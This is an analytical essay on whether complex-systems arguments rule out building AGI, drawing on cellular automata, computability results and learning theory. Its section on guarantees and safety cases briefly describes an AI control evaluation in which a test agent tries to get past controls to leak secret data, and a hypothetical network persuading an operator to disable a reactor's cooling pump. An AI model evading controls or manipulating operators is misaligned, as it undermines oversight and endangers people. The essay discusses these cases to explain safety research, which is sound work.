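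Matching a mind's function is also easier than forecasting the weather in one respect, because a forecaster has to predict a particular atmosphere, while the builder of an AGI does not have to reproduce a particular person. Simon points out that nobody can predict far in advance exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a typical one. Similarly, a program might make different choices from the person it was modelled on and be just as intelligent. He compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but still made music.

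One objection is that a simulated mind might not really think, just as a simulated hurricane doesn't blow roofs off. Rapaport answers that an imitation of information can be the real thing, as when a program that simulates adding up a bill actually adds it up.

Being unable to model a complex system exactly doesn't imply being unable to match what it does, but that alone doesn't make AGI feasible. Conventional weather forecasters start from well-tested equations for how air moves, and nobody has comparable equations for thought. Landgrebe and Smith are right that this is a serious gap, but as Rapaport said, it is a gap in present knowledge.

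### Their response to language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, within months of the book's publication. Smith classed it as narrow AI despite its range of subjects. He argued that it deals with a fixed substitute for the world, which its training data defines much as software defines the world of a video game. Two years after the release, he wrote that "nothing has changed in our arguments". The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) adds a chapter on the status of physics, and its publisher says the core argument remains the same.

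The video-game comparison describes a trained network fairly well, since the network's parameters usually stay fixed until the next release. But the network can respond to input that wasn't in its training data, such as a story from this morning's news that a user types in.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that nobody could collect enough data to train a machine to hold conversations, because after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. They are right about the number, since if every remark had a thousand sensible replies, four replies in a row would give 10¹² possibilities, and the galaxy has a few hundred billion stars. But the number of cases matters only if the learner has to see most of them. A child who has learned long multiplication from a few dozen examples can multiply any pair of hundred-digit numbers, and there are about 10²⁰⁰ such pairs.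 Landgrebe and Smith would say that conversation lacks the regularity of multiplication, but the number of possible conversations doesn't support that claim about language.

Their position has testable consequences. Smith expects that narrow AI will never succeed at resolving a dispute, managing a company or commanding a special forces squadron. *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence* (Kinsella 2025) quotes him predicting that no machine will beat people at poker if the players can see each other. Smith has partly conceded on language. He now lists producing and interpreting it among the few intellectual tasks where narrow AI has shown the ability people were looking for, although the first edition, as Rapaport quotes it, called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. He must therefore mean something more by mastery, possibly the ability to keep up a conversation that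 meets people's psychologically demanding needs. The 2024 reply says that chatbots can't do this, although they can react to users.

A remark in the same reply damages step 3. Landgrebe and Smith say that engineers can build a machine to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Yet they also quote Landgrebe describing the design of deep neural networks, including ChatGPT, as "like alchemy", with designers trying different data and architectures until something works. If that is accurate, engineers already build useful machines without being able to predict what they will do. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the finished network is itself a mathematical model, since it is a very long equation. But then step 3 requires only that a suitable program exist, and step 4 simply asserts that none does.

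## Whether a system's behaviour can be derived from its rules

Landgrebe and Smith did not prove that a mind cannot be modelled, nor did Loosemore prove that a complex system's behaviour cannot be derived from its rules. Mathematicians have proved several results about computer programs and cellular automata that sound like Loosemore's claim. But these results concern methods that would have to work for every program or every automaton, whereas a builder needs a method for one design.

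### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem starts by assuming that someone has written a program H that reads any program, together with its input, and correctly reports whether that program would ever finish. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. D reads a program and uses H to check whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. D runs forever if H reports "yes" and stops if H reports "no". When D is run on its own text, it therefore runs forever if H reports that it will finish, and finishes if H reports that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

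Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs share or that none has. For example, no checker that reads a power station's software can always tell whether it will ever switch off the cooling pump. An instruction that switches the pump off could be added to the end of any program P that has no connection to the pump. The combined program would switch off the pump only if P finishes, so a checker that was right about every program would solve the halting problem.

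These theorems apply to the Game of Life because it is universal, meaning that a suitable pattern can carry out any computation. A stream of gliders can serve as a signal, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0, and collisions between streams can perform logical operations. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) mentions working computers among the patterns people have built. A designer can also make such a computer erase itself when its program finishes, so no method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the board will end up empty.

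The theorem closest to Loosemore's claim is about rules rather than starting patterns. The limit set of a cellular automaton contains the configurations that can still occur after any number of steps, and is one way to describe the automaton's long-run behaviour. Jarkko Kari proved in 1994 that no general method can decide any non-trivial property of the limit set from the automaton's rule. *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (2010) extends this to one-dimensional automata with a fixed number of states, where only one non-trivial property can be decided. *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (2021) proves a similar result for, roughly, the behaviour that typical starting configurations lead to.

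It is therefore a theorem that no single procedure can take the local rule of any automaton and reliably answer questions about its global behaviour. That is a strong result in Loosemore's favour, but it leaves open whether someone can answer the same questions for a particular rule, perhaps with a method that works for no other.

The theorems also require unlimited space. *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) points out that running a finite board will always settle whether it halts, because the board has only finitely many states and must eventually repeat one. Even a 10-by-10 board has 2¹⁰⁰ states, so this could in principle take a very long time, but real boards of that size settle quickly. Physical computers also have finite memory, so strictly speaking, no question about what one will do by itself is undecidable. The difficulty becomes one of computational complexity, as in Goertzel's definition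 of unpredictable emergence.

Deriving a system's behaviour from its rules can still be very difficult. In *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, Salo and Törmä (2022) proved that the reachability problem for Life (roughly, whether the game can ever reach a given configuration) is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Most theorists think the worst cases of such problems take exponential time, but nobody has proved it.

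### Computational irreducibility

A process is computationally irreducible, in Wolfram's sense, if no shortcut gives its outcome faster than running it step by step. A lone glider in Conway's Game of Life has a shortcut. It moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so its position can be calculated without running the steps: after a million, it will be 250,000 cells further along its diagonal.

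That definition is hard to make exact. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) explains that someone might reach step n by a route that differs slightly from the system's own steps but is no real improvement on them. We would still want to call the system irreducible, so the definition has to specify how different a route must be to count as a shortcut. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proposed a formal definition that allows for such slightly different routes. They proved that if a process is irreducible in their sense, no computation of its nth state can be faster than simulating it.

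There is a precise concept of computational irreducibility and a theorem about it, but it remains a conjecture that the systems people care about are irreducible. Wolfram based his view that most complex-looking automata are irreducible on numerical experiments, and *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) describes that view as a conjecture. Nobody has proved that weather, economies or brains are irreducible.

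Universality is some evidence that a system is irreducible, because no finite computation can settle every question about what a universal system will eventually do. But Conway's Game of Life is universal and its gliders are still easy to predict, so a system can be irreducible in general and contain many patterns that can be predicted by shortcuts. An AGI's builders would rarely need to know its exact state a million steps ahead. They would want to know whether it learns, reasons soundly and keeps to its purpose, and those questions may have shorter answers even if the system's detailed behaviour is irreducible.

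### A program that lists every regular form

Loosemore's most definite mathematical claim was that no function turns the rules of Life into descriptions of "All of the regular forms, not just some".

Taken literally, the claim is false for the most familiar forms. A short program can eventually list every finite pattern that repeats, whether it stays in place or travels. For each number n, starting from 1, the program runs every pattern that fits in a square n cells wide for n steps and prints those that reappear within that time. The glider fits in a square three cells wide and repeats after four steps, so the program lists it by n = 4, when there are only 65,536 patterns to try. With a slightly different test, the program could also list guns, which reappear along with the gliders they have sent out.

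Loosemore would have objected, reasonably, that this program only automates watching boards, and that he had asked for analytic mathematics. The program is also far too slow to be practical. The first glider gun, which Bill Gosper found in 1970, occupies a rectangle of 36 by 9 cells, and there are about 3 × 10⁹⁷ ways to fill that rectangle. Even if each took a single operation to check, a computer running at Lloyd's limit since the Big Bang would need a mass about 75 times that of Jupiter to check them all.

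The list also cannot show that a pattern doesn't exist, even with more hardware, because a pattern that hasn't appeared yet may still appear. Before 2023, someone waiting for a pattern that repeats every 19 steps could not have told from the list whether one would ever appear.

So Loosemore's claim holds only if "function" means a formula that produces the forms without anything like a search. That version is plausible but unproven. It also sets a very demanding standard, since engineers can design a machine without a formula for every possible machine.

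A computer search is sometimes a better way to find regular forms than watching boards. Salo and Törmä used a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a long list of logical conditions, to look for repeating arrangements that could have arisen in only one way. They found the first known stable pattern that no collision of gliders can build.

### How people built oscillators of every period

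An oscillator is a pattern that stays in one place and repeats after a fixed number of steps, called its period. By the turn of the millennium, enthusiasts had found oscillators of all but twelve periods, the smallest being 19 and the largest 53. They found the last of these in July 2023, which proved that Life has oscillators of every period. Brown and colleagues explain how they did it. Their account is unusually good evidence about designing global behaviour because Life's rules are fully known and thousands of people have worked on them for half a century.

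Patterns with long periods can be built using a component that turns a glider through a right angle and then returns to its original state. Mike Playle found a small one, the Snark, in 2013, using a program that searches for useful arrangements of stable patterns. A Snark is ready for another glider after 43 steps. Four Snarks at the corners of a tilted rectangle send a glider round a closed loop. If the sides of the rectangle measure n and m diagonals, a lap takes 8(n + m + 1) steps, including a delay of two steps at each corner. With eight gliders evenly spaced around the loop, each reaches the next one's position after an eighth of a lap, so the whole pattern repeats every n + m + 1 steps. For example, setting n to 49 and m to 50 gives a period of 100.

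This recipe starts with a desired global behaviour and produces an arrangement of cells that has it, for every period from 43 upwards. The designer can know the loop's period without running it. The designer can also ignore individual cells and reason about gliders and Snarks, which behave predictably as long as they are properly spaced.

The recipe fails for periods below 43 because the next glider arrives before the Snark has recovered. People had to find these oscillators one at a time, combining human insight with computer search in several ways. In 2000, Jason Summers's program found a period-38 pattern that worked only when repeated endlessly across the grid. David Raucci turned it into a finite oscillator in 2022 by fitting its edges with a component that another enthusiast had discovered. Hand experiments produced the first period-23 oscillator in 2019. One attempt almost worked but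 kept pushing a small object one cell out of place, so Luka Okanishi added a second copy of the pattern, running out of step with the first, to push the object back.

For the last two periods, 19 and 41, the searchers used programs that surround an active pattern with "catalysts", objects that disturb it and then recover, hoping that the active pattern would re-form. Brown and colleagues compare each result to a roll of the dice, because nobody can specify the period in advance. But the searchers had improved their odds. One of them had counted which active patterns turn up most often among 10 million small ones, and others had tested which catalysts are most likely to survive. The better programs also stopped testing an arrangement as soon as a catalyst broke. Mitchell Riley found period 19 by searching symmetrical arrangements. For period 41, a program by Nico Brown kept finding patterns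 that repeated with the right period but gave off only short-lived sparks where a glider was needed. Once the program was changed to use those sparks, it quickly found a working combination.

The universality that makes general questions about Life undecidable also lets people build so much in it. Mathematicians knew from the early days of Life that at most finitely many oscillator periods could be missing, because the game allows universal constructors, patterns that build other patterns from instructions. A constructor could rebuild a glider-turning component after every use, so mathematicians knew decades before anyone found the Snark that some such component had to exist. A constructor can also copy itself. In 2010, Andrew Wade announced Gemini, a pattern that builds a copy of itself some distance away and destroys the original.

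Goertzel's side can conclude from this that people can engineer a system whose global behaviour has no general theory, by finding components that behave reliably and combining them. Loosemore's side can point out that nobody deduced the Snark from the rules. People found it by searching, more than forty years after the game was published. Large gaps in knowledge also remain. When Brown and colleagues wrote, for example, nobody knew whether a period-7 oscillator exists in which no cell stays live the whole time.

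The comparison with a mind also gives the engineers too much credit. They keep the rest of the grid empty, and one stray glider can wreck a Snark loop, whereas an AGI would have to cope with whatever happened around it. The engineers also choose starting cells under fixed rules, but Loosemore asked Conway about choosing the rules.

### Simple laws at a larger scale

Physicists often predict a large system's behaviour without tracking its parts. For example, they can calculate the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) tested whether the same approach works for cellular automata, including ones that seem irreducible.

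Israeli and Goldenfeld used Wolfram's elementary automata, which consist of a single row of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with one larger cell that recorded only some of its information, and looked for a rule that determined the larger cells' next states from their current states alone. They called this coarse-graining. It has to be exact, meaning that running the original for N steps and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and running the new rule for one step.

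Rule 146 is their best example. It makes a cell black at the next step if the cell and both its neighbours are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting pattern looks random. But if we group the cells in threes and count a block as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128. Rule 128 makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours were black at the previous step, so solid black regions shrink steadily from both ends.

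A reader can check the reason by hand. If three cells in a row are all black after a step, the middle one must have been black before it. Had it been white, it would have turned black only if exactly one of its neighbours was black, and that neighbour would then have turned white because it had a white cell beside it. The middle cell stayed black only because both its neighbours were black. The same argument applies to those two neighbours, so the three cells and the one on each side of them must all have been black. A solid run of 90 black cells therefore loses one cell at each end per step and disappears after 45 steps, regardless of the cells around it.

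This derives large-scale behaviour from local rules in a system that looks disorderly up close. Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, since a system can be irreducible in detail and still have a simple, predictive theory at a coarser scale.

The figure of 240 makes the result sound stronger than it is. Many of the 256 rules are simple to begin with, and nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is universal, and Israeli and Goldenfeld considered it the only elementary rule proven irreducible. The simple law they found for it is that the sequence white, black, white, black, white never appears after the start. This prediction is correct, but it is almost no help in working out what a computation in rule 110 will do.

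Israeli and Goldenfeld later found a somewhat better case in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, using a universal automaton with 14 states whose designers had left part of its rule unspecified. When they set the unspecified part to "stay the same", a much simpler automaton correctly tracked three kinds of lasting structure in it and ignored everything else. They also argued that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale, but they supported this with numerical experiments, not a proof, and some of the resulting simple laws would be as uninformative as the one for rule 110.

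The other 16 rules are 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) comments that the large-scale approach doesn't seem to reveal much about rule 30. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the search for laws within the elementary family to blocks of seven cells. At the time, it was still an open question whether these 16 rules can be coarse-grained at all.

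Even when a large-scale law offers a shortcut, finding it can take a great deal of computation, because it requires a search through many possible simplifications. With blocks of four cells, there are 65,534 ways to simplify each block to black or white, leaving out the two that make every block the same colour. With blocks of seven, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Song and Grochow's program builds each simplification piece by piece and drops it at the first contradiction, much as alpha-beta pruning drops a bad chess move. For blocks of four, this cut the number of comparisons from about 17 billion to about 80 million.

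It would help a builder to know whether the properties that matter in an AGI are easy to derive, like the shrinking black regions of rule 146, or not, like the outcome of a computation in rule 110. Results about automata cannot settle this. They do show that Loosemore needs an argument about the particular behaviour to get from tangled parts to underivable behaviour, because the same system can have global properties of both kinds.

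### Whether anyone can guarantee good behaviour

Loosemore applied his argument to safety in September 2005. He told Yudkowsky that if working AGI systems are complex, then "guarantees are impossible", and looking for absolute ones is a waste of time. He added that this did not apply to other indications of friendliness.

Two weeks later, Wilson explained to the same list why he and the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, still wanted strong predictability. He argued that an AI's goals will probably change unpredictably unless its designers tightly constrain how they can change. He also thought that people who are confident something will work, but have no technical argument for it, are usually wrong. The requirement was narrower than Loosemore's objection suggests. Wilson wanted assurance that the system's goals would stay within certain bounds, but he did not need to predict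 its particular thoughts or actions and was happy with any amount of complexity inside those bounds.

Loosemore said that a complex AGI would come without guarantees, and Wilson said that nobody should build an AGI without them. Both can be right, in which case nobody should build a complex AGI. They disagreed about whether any other kind could work. Loosemore thought that all the indications were against it. Wilson was optimistic, but he offered this only as a personal opinion, and the theory he relied on assumed unlimited computing power. He conceded that someone might well build an AI through emergence, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but called this a "really bad idea". If the guarantee proved impossible, he was prepared to fall back on the best probabilistic methods.

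Loosemore's own claim goes too far if it means that complexity in one respect rules out guarantees in every respect. Rule 146's output looks random, yet a run of 90 black cells is guaranteed to be gone in 45 steps. Rice's theorem allows such guarantees too. It rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but not one that approves only the programs it has proved safe. Such a checker would reject many safe programs, and designers would have to write software that it could approve. Wilson had roughly this in mind when he proposed restricting how components could interact, so that any combination of acceptable components would also be acceptable.

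Engineers can sometimes prove something useful about a system without understanding its complex part. Suppose a neural network runs the power station, but its commands reach the cooling pump only through a short program that blocks any order to switch the pump off while the reactor is hot. Engineers can prove that this program never passes on such an order, whatever the network does. But the proof holds only if the temperature sensor is accurate, and the network could still persuade an operator to switch the pump off by hand. Wilson wanted a much stronger proof, about what the system is trying to achieve. That would require someone to identify the goals inside the program and state exactly which ones are acceptable.

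### Proofs and safety cases since 2024

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues revived the idea of strong guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can limit the probability of harm without ruling harm out.

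System complexity also limits proofs that depend on a model of the world. If a coarse-graining is exact, anything proved about the simple rule also holds for the detailed one, as with rules 128 and 146. Nobody has an exact coarse-graining of a city or a market, so a proof about either would be only as reliable as the approximate model it used. This matters less for a narrow task with well-understood physics, such as keeping the pump running, than for an AGI that acts freely among people.

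A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that an AI developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. None of these requires deriving the system's behaviour from its parts. They are much closer to the "other indications" that Loosemore allowed for than to the guarantees he rejected.

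Tomek Korbak, Clymer and colleagues worked through an example in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), in which a company wants to use an AI agent internally but fears that it might leak secret data. One team sets up the controls, and another makes a version of the agent try to get past them in a test environment. The company then estimates the risk in real use from how often the attacks succeed. The estimate holds only if the attacks are about as good as anything the agent could manage itself and the controls work as well in real use as in the test. Loosemore's worry applies most directly to the second condition, since he expected complexity to appear after a system had left its protected surroundings and run for a long time. The company can reduce that risk by limiting what the agent may do and continuing to test it, but it would be relying on evidence of the agent's past behaviour,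 not on a proof.

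## Whether local rules can be found for a wanted behaviour

A designer starts with only a behaviour in mind and must find parts that will produce it, whereas a company writing a safety case already has a system to test. In *Non-deterministic density classification with diffusive probabilistic cellular automata*, Fukś calls this the inverse problem, which for a cellular automaton means finding a local rule that gives a desired global behaviour. If analysis doesn't help, the designer has to search. System complexity then becomes a computational problem, because the work required is the number of candidates tried multiplied by the work of testing each one. Loosemore assumed, in warning about a planet-sized computer, that a failed candidate gives no hint about where to look next. Researchers can test that assumption on small systems.

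### The density classification task

Researchers have studied the inverse problem mostly through one task. It uses a ring of cells, each starting as black or white at random. All the cells follow the same rule, and each responds only to its own colour and the colours of a few neighbours on either side. The whole ring should settle on whichever colour more than half of the cells had at the start. An ordinary program can do this by counting, but a cell that stores only one colour can't keep a count.

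The obvious rule is for each cell to take the majority colour in its neighbourhood. The left side of the diagram shows this rule on a ring of seven cells, four of them black (#), where each neighbourhood is a cell and the two cells next to it. The last cell in each row is next to the first.

```
local majority only       traffic rule, then local majority

start   # # # . # . .     start      # # # . # . .
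step 1  # # # # . . .     traffic    # # . # . # .
step 2  # # # # . . .     majority   # # # . # . #
                          majority   # # # # . # #
                          majority   # # # # # # #
```

The ring on the left freezes after one step, because every cell now matches at least one of its neighbours. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, tested a version of the local majority rule with three neighbours on each side, and it scored zero on rings of 149, 599 and 999 cells. This fits Loosemore's complaint about people who try to get a global behaviour by putting the same behaviour into every part. But the result also depends on how the cells are connected. Balbi, Perrot and colleagues (2026), in *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem*, found networks with other connections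 in which the local majority rule does give the global majority.

The right side of the diagram starts with the "traffic rule", which moves each black cell one place to the right if that place is white, like a car moving into a gap. The number of black cells never changes, but after enough steps no two cells of the minority colour are next to each other. The local majority rule can then remove them. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* shows that this pair gives the right answer every time. Both rules are among the 256 elementary ones, so someone could have found the pair by trying all 65,536 combinations. But something outside the ring has to tell every cell when to change rules.

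### Searching 2¹²⁸ rules

The standard task allows only one rule. With three neighbours on each side, a neighbourhood of seven cells has 128 possible colourings. A rule gives one of two results for each, so there are 2¹²⁸ rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing one rule on 10,000 random rings of 149 cells, for up to 298 steps each, takes about 440 million cell updates. A supercomputer that made 10¹⁸ updates a second would need about 350 billion times the age of the universe to test every rule. With four neighbours on each side there are 2⁵¹² rules, and the galaxy-sized computer could perform one operation for only about one in every 2 × 10⁴³ of them.

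Crutchfield and colleagues searched the smaller space with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on evolution. Each run began with 100 random rules. The algorithm tested each rule on 100 starting rings, kept the best 20, and made 80 new rules by splicing together pairs of survivors and flipping a few entries at random. After 100 rounds, a run had tried about 8,000 different rules. The team's 300 runs tried about 2.4 million in total, a tiny share of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible rules.

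In 280 of the runs, the algorithm produced rules that used a crude strategy. Such a rule turns the ring one colour, such as black, unless the ring starts with a solid block of about seven or eight white cells, which then spreads until the ring is white. These blocks are more common when most cells are white, so the strategy beats guessing on a ring of 149 cells. On a ring of 999 cells, blocks of both colours are almost certain to occur, and the advantage disappears. Another 11 runs produced rules that gave the same answer almost every time.

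The remaining nine runs found better rules. In one of them, small patches first turn solid black or solid white. Where a black patch has a white one on its right, the boundary between them stays still. Where a white patch has a black one on its right, a checkerboard appears and grows into both patches at the same speed. It reaches the far end of the smaller patch first and wipes that patch out, so the larger patch can expand even though no cell can measure the size of either. The same process repeats with larger and larger patches until one colour fills the ring.

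The table gives the percentage of random starts that each kind of rule classified correctly, as Crutchfield and colleagues reported. Results for the same rule typically vary by about half a percentage point between tests.

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spreading blocks (genetic algorithm) | 65.6 | 52.3 | 50.4 |
| Moving boundaries (genetic algorithm) | 77.5 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
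| Best rule from genetic programming | 82.8 | 76.5 | 72.3 |
| Best co-evolved rule | 86.3 | 82.2 | 80.4 |

Genetic programming evolves formulas instead of tables of results. The team that applied it used about 2,500 times as much computation as Crutchfield and colleagues. In *Coevolutionary Learning*, Juillé and Pollack (1998) obtained the best rule in the table by evolving the test cases along with the rules. Their method rewarded starting rings that helped distinguish good rules from bad ones, so the tests got harder as the rules improved.

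A rule designed by hand matched or beat those found by the genetic algorithm, and only later searches did clearly better. Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin designed it in 1978 while studying how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, and it turned out to classify about 80% of starts correctly. It works through moving boundaries much like those in the table, and its score falls more slowly on large rings than the co-evolved rule's.

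The search reached the winning strategy in steps, although nobody could have read that strategy off the 128 entries of the rule's table. Crutchfield and colleagues traced the ancestors of their best rule and found scores of 50%, 51.3%, 59.5%, 69.1% and 73.5%, before the best rule itself scored 77.5%. One of the larger gains came when a kind of boundary stopped drifting sideways, so that neither black nor white patches had an unfair advantage. The team also built a simplified model that followed only the boundaries and their collisions. It predicted the best rule's score exactly but was off by more than five percentage points for one of the ancestors.

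This is a small counterexample to Loosemore's claim that a mechanism's form has "no relationship at all" to what it does. The rule's entries look arbitrary, but similar rules had similar enough scores for the search to make progress, and people could explain the result afterwards. However, 97% of the runs never found the better strategy, which gives him some support. A team that did only ten runs would probably have seen only crude tricks and failures. Rules found by search can also be hard to explain. Ferreira (2002), in *Discovery of the Boolean Functions to the Best Density-Classification Rules*, noted that people knew the two best co-evolved rules only as strings of output bits. She evolved logical formulas that reproduce them exactly, but each formula joins nine smaller ones and is hardly easier to understand than the bits.

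### Why no rule is perfect

Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no single two-colour rule can classify rings of every size without error. *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (Fatès, Marcovici and Taati, 2016) reports that a simpler proof from 2013 covers grids of any dimension.

A perfect rule can never change which colour is in the majority, because the ring after one step is also a possible start, and the rule would then take it to the wrong colour. Suppose that one step turned some arrangement of cells into one with more black cells. We could make a ring from thousands of copies of that arrangement, and add solid stretches of black and white so that white had a majority of one cell. A perfect rule has to leave solid stretches unchanged except at their edges, so one step would add thousands of black cells and put black in the majority. A perfect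 rule can therefore never add black cells, and by the same reasoning it can never remove any. But a rule that never changes the number of black cells can't turn a mixed ring all black, as a perfect rule must when black is in the majority.

A designer can largely avoid this limit by accepting a small chance of error. Fatès and colleagues report that if each cell follows the traffic rule most of the time and the local majority rule occasionally, at random, the chance of a wrong answer on a ring can be as small as the designer likes. The ring takes longer to settle as that chance gets smaller.

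The proof also doesn't show how good an imperfect rule can be. Crutchfield and colleagues thought about 85% was close to the upper limit for rings of 149 cells. Wolz and de Oliveira, in *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*, later reported a few thousand rules better than the best then known.

People can sometimes find a rule that works even when the space of possible rules is very large. In the parity task, the ring should turn black if it starts with an odd number of black cells, and white otherwise. *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet* (2024) notes that this task has a perfect rule with four neighbours on each side. There are 2⁵¹² rules with that neighbourhood, so nobody can have found this one by trying them all.

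### Gradient descent on rules

A genetic algorithm changes a rule at random and gets one number, the score, from each test. Gradient descent gets much more information. If a rule depends on thousands of adjustable numbers, it calculates how a small change in each would alter the final error, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce that error. This doesn't work directly on an ordinary automaton, because each entry in the rule is either black or white and can't be changed slightly. In *Differentiable cellular automata*, Martin (2017) proposed rules that act on probabilities of colours, so that gradients would exist and could lead to ordinary rules with desired properties.

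*Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, published in 2020 by Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues, showed that training can find a local rule that grows a chosen picture. Each cell held a short list of numbers, some for its colour and the rest free for any use. Every cell used the same small neural network to update its numbers from their current values and those of its neighbours. The team chose a picture, such as a lizard, and a way to measure error, then trained the network until a single live cell grew into the picture. Some versions fell apart or kept growing if they ran for longer than they had in training, so the team also trained the network to keep the picture stable and to regrow parts that had been cut away.

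These networks are hard to interpret. Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, replaced them with circuits of logic gates, which compute simple functions such as AND and OR. Their method works like this:

1. Lay out a circuit with fixed wiring, in which every gate has two inputs. There are 16 possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs, and training has to choose one for each gate. All cells use the same circuit.
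2. Replace yes and no with numbers between 0 and 1. AND becomes a × b, and OR becomes a + b − a × b. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.72 and OR gives 0.98. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 functions.
3. Run the grid for a set number of steps and add up the squared differences between the result and the target picture.
4. Work backwards through all the steps to calculate how the weights in each gate affect that total, and adjust them slightly. Repeat this many times.
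5. Give each gate the function with the largest weight. The result is an ordinary digital circuit that uses only 0 and 1.

The method produced a circuit that grows the outline of a lizard on a 20-by-20 grid in 12 steps. The circuit's roughly 4,500 gates can be set in about 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ combinations, although many behave identically. The galaxy-sized computer could try only a negligible fraction of these, but gradient descent found one that works. The same circuit also grew the lizard on a 40-by-40 grid.

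A second circuit produced a checkerboard from random noise. The team scored only the final picture, so the training didn't specify how the pattern should form. The pattern spread from the bottom left to the top right. Five gates were left after the team removed those that made no difference. The circuit also repaired the pattern after a block of cells had been switched off and on again, which nobody had trained it to do.

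Miotti and colleagues also trained a circuit that reproduced the rules of the Game of Life perfectly. This result is less useful to a designer, because the circuit learned a known local rule from examples that gave the correct next state for all 512 possible neighbourhoods. Loosemore had asked how Conway could have started from the patterns he wanted and worked back to the rules, and only the picture experiments are comparable to that.

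The difficulty of finding local rules for a given task held back Toffoli and Margolus, who built cellular-automaton hardware in the 1980s and 1990s. Miotti and colleagues suggest that their method now makes it possible to find such rules. They have demonstrated it only on a checkerboard, a lizard and some coloured stripes, so the claim is premature. They admit that larger tasks remain hard, because the training is numerically unstable and needs a lot of manual adjustment. *A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation* (2025) adds that the method mainly suits regular grids and values between 0 and 1, and that even basic arithmetic is awkward to express in logic gates.

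The method also has a limit that better engineering would not remove, because gradient descent improves only what its measure of error captures. When the goal is a picture, the trainer can measure how wrong each cell is. But nobody can write down the correct state of every part of a thinking machine, so a designer who wants intelligence needs some other measure, such as the accuracy of next-word prediction, which developers of large language models use. Still, the method weakens the argument that the builder must go through the catalogue because nobody can deduce the mechanism. With a gradient, the builder can calculate how each local part affects the global result without a theory of why the parts work.

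### A claimed proof that learning a mind is intractable

Training an AI to behave like a human could still need an impossible amount of computation. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved this in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024). They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions for building a human-like AI from data. Guerzhoy (2024) sets out and disputes their argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

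Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, within a given length limit, whose responses to new situations are human-like more often than random choices would be. The margin can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations get longer, and she is allowed to fail most of the time. These demands are modest, so a proof that no efficient method can meet them would be impressive.

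The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task to a problem that theorists already consider intractable. In that problem, someone has a source of examples and must find out whether a short, efficient program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, she could run it on these examples and test the program it produced. A program that beat chance would show that the examples were predictable, and repeated failure would suggest that they were not. Her method would therefore give her a fast way to solve the supposedly intractable problem.

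Guerzhoy objects that the examples in the hard problem need not have anything to do with people. They can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its output with a cryptographic function. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on such a source, so Dr Ingenia could conclude nothing from that failure. The proof works only if her method has to learn from every source. In that case, the theorem is that no efficient method can learn everything learnable in principle, which theorists had accepted since the 1980s.

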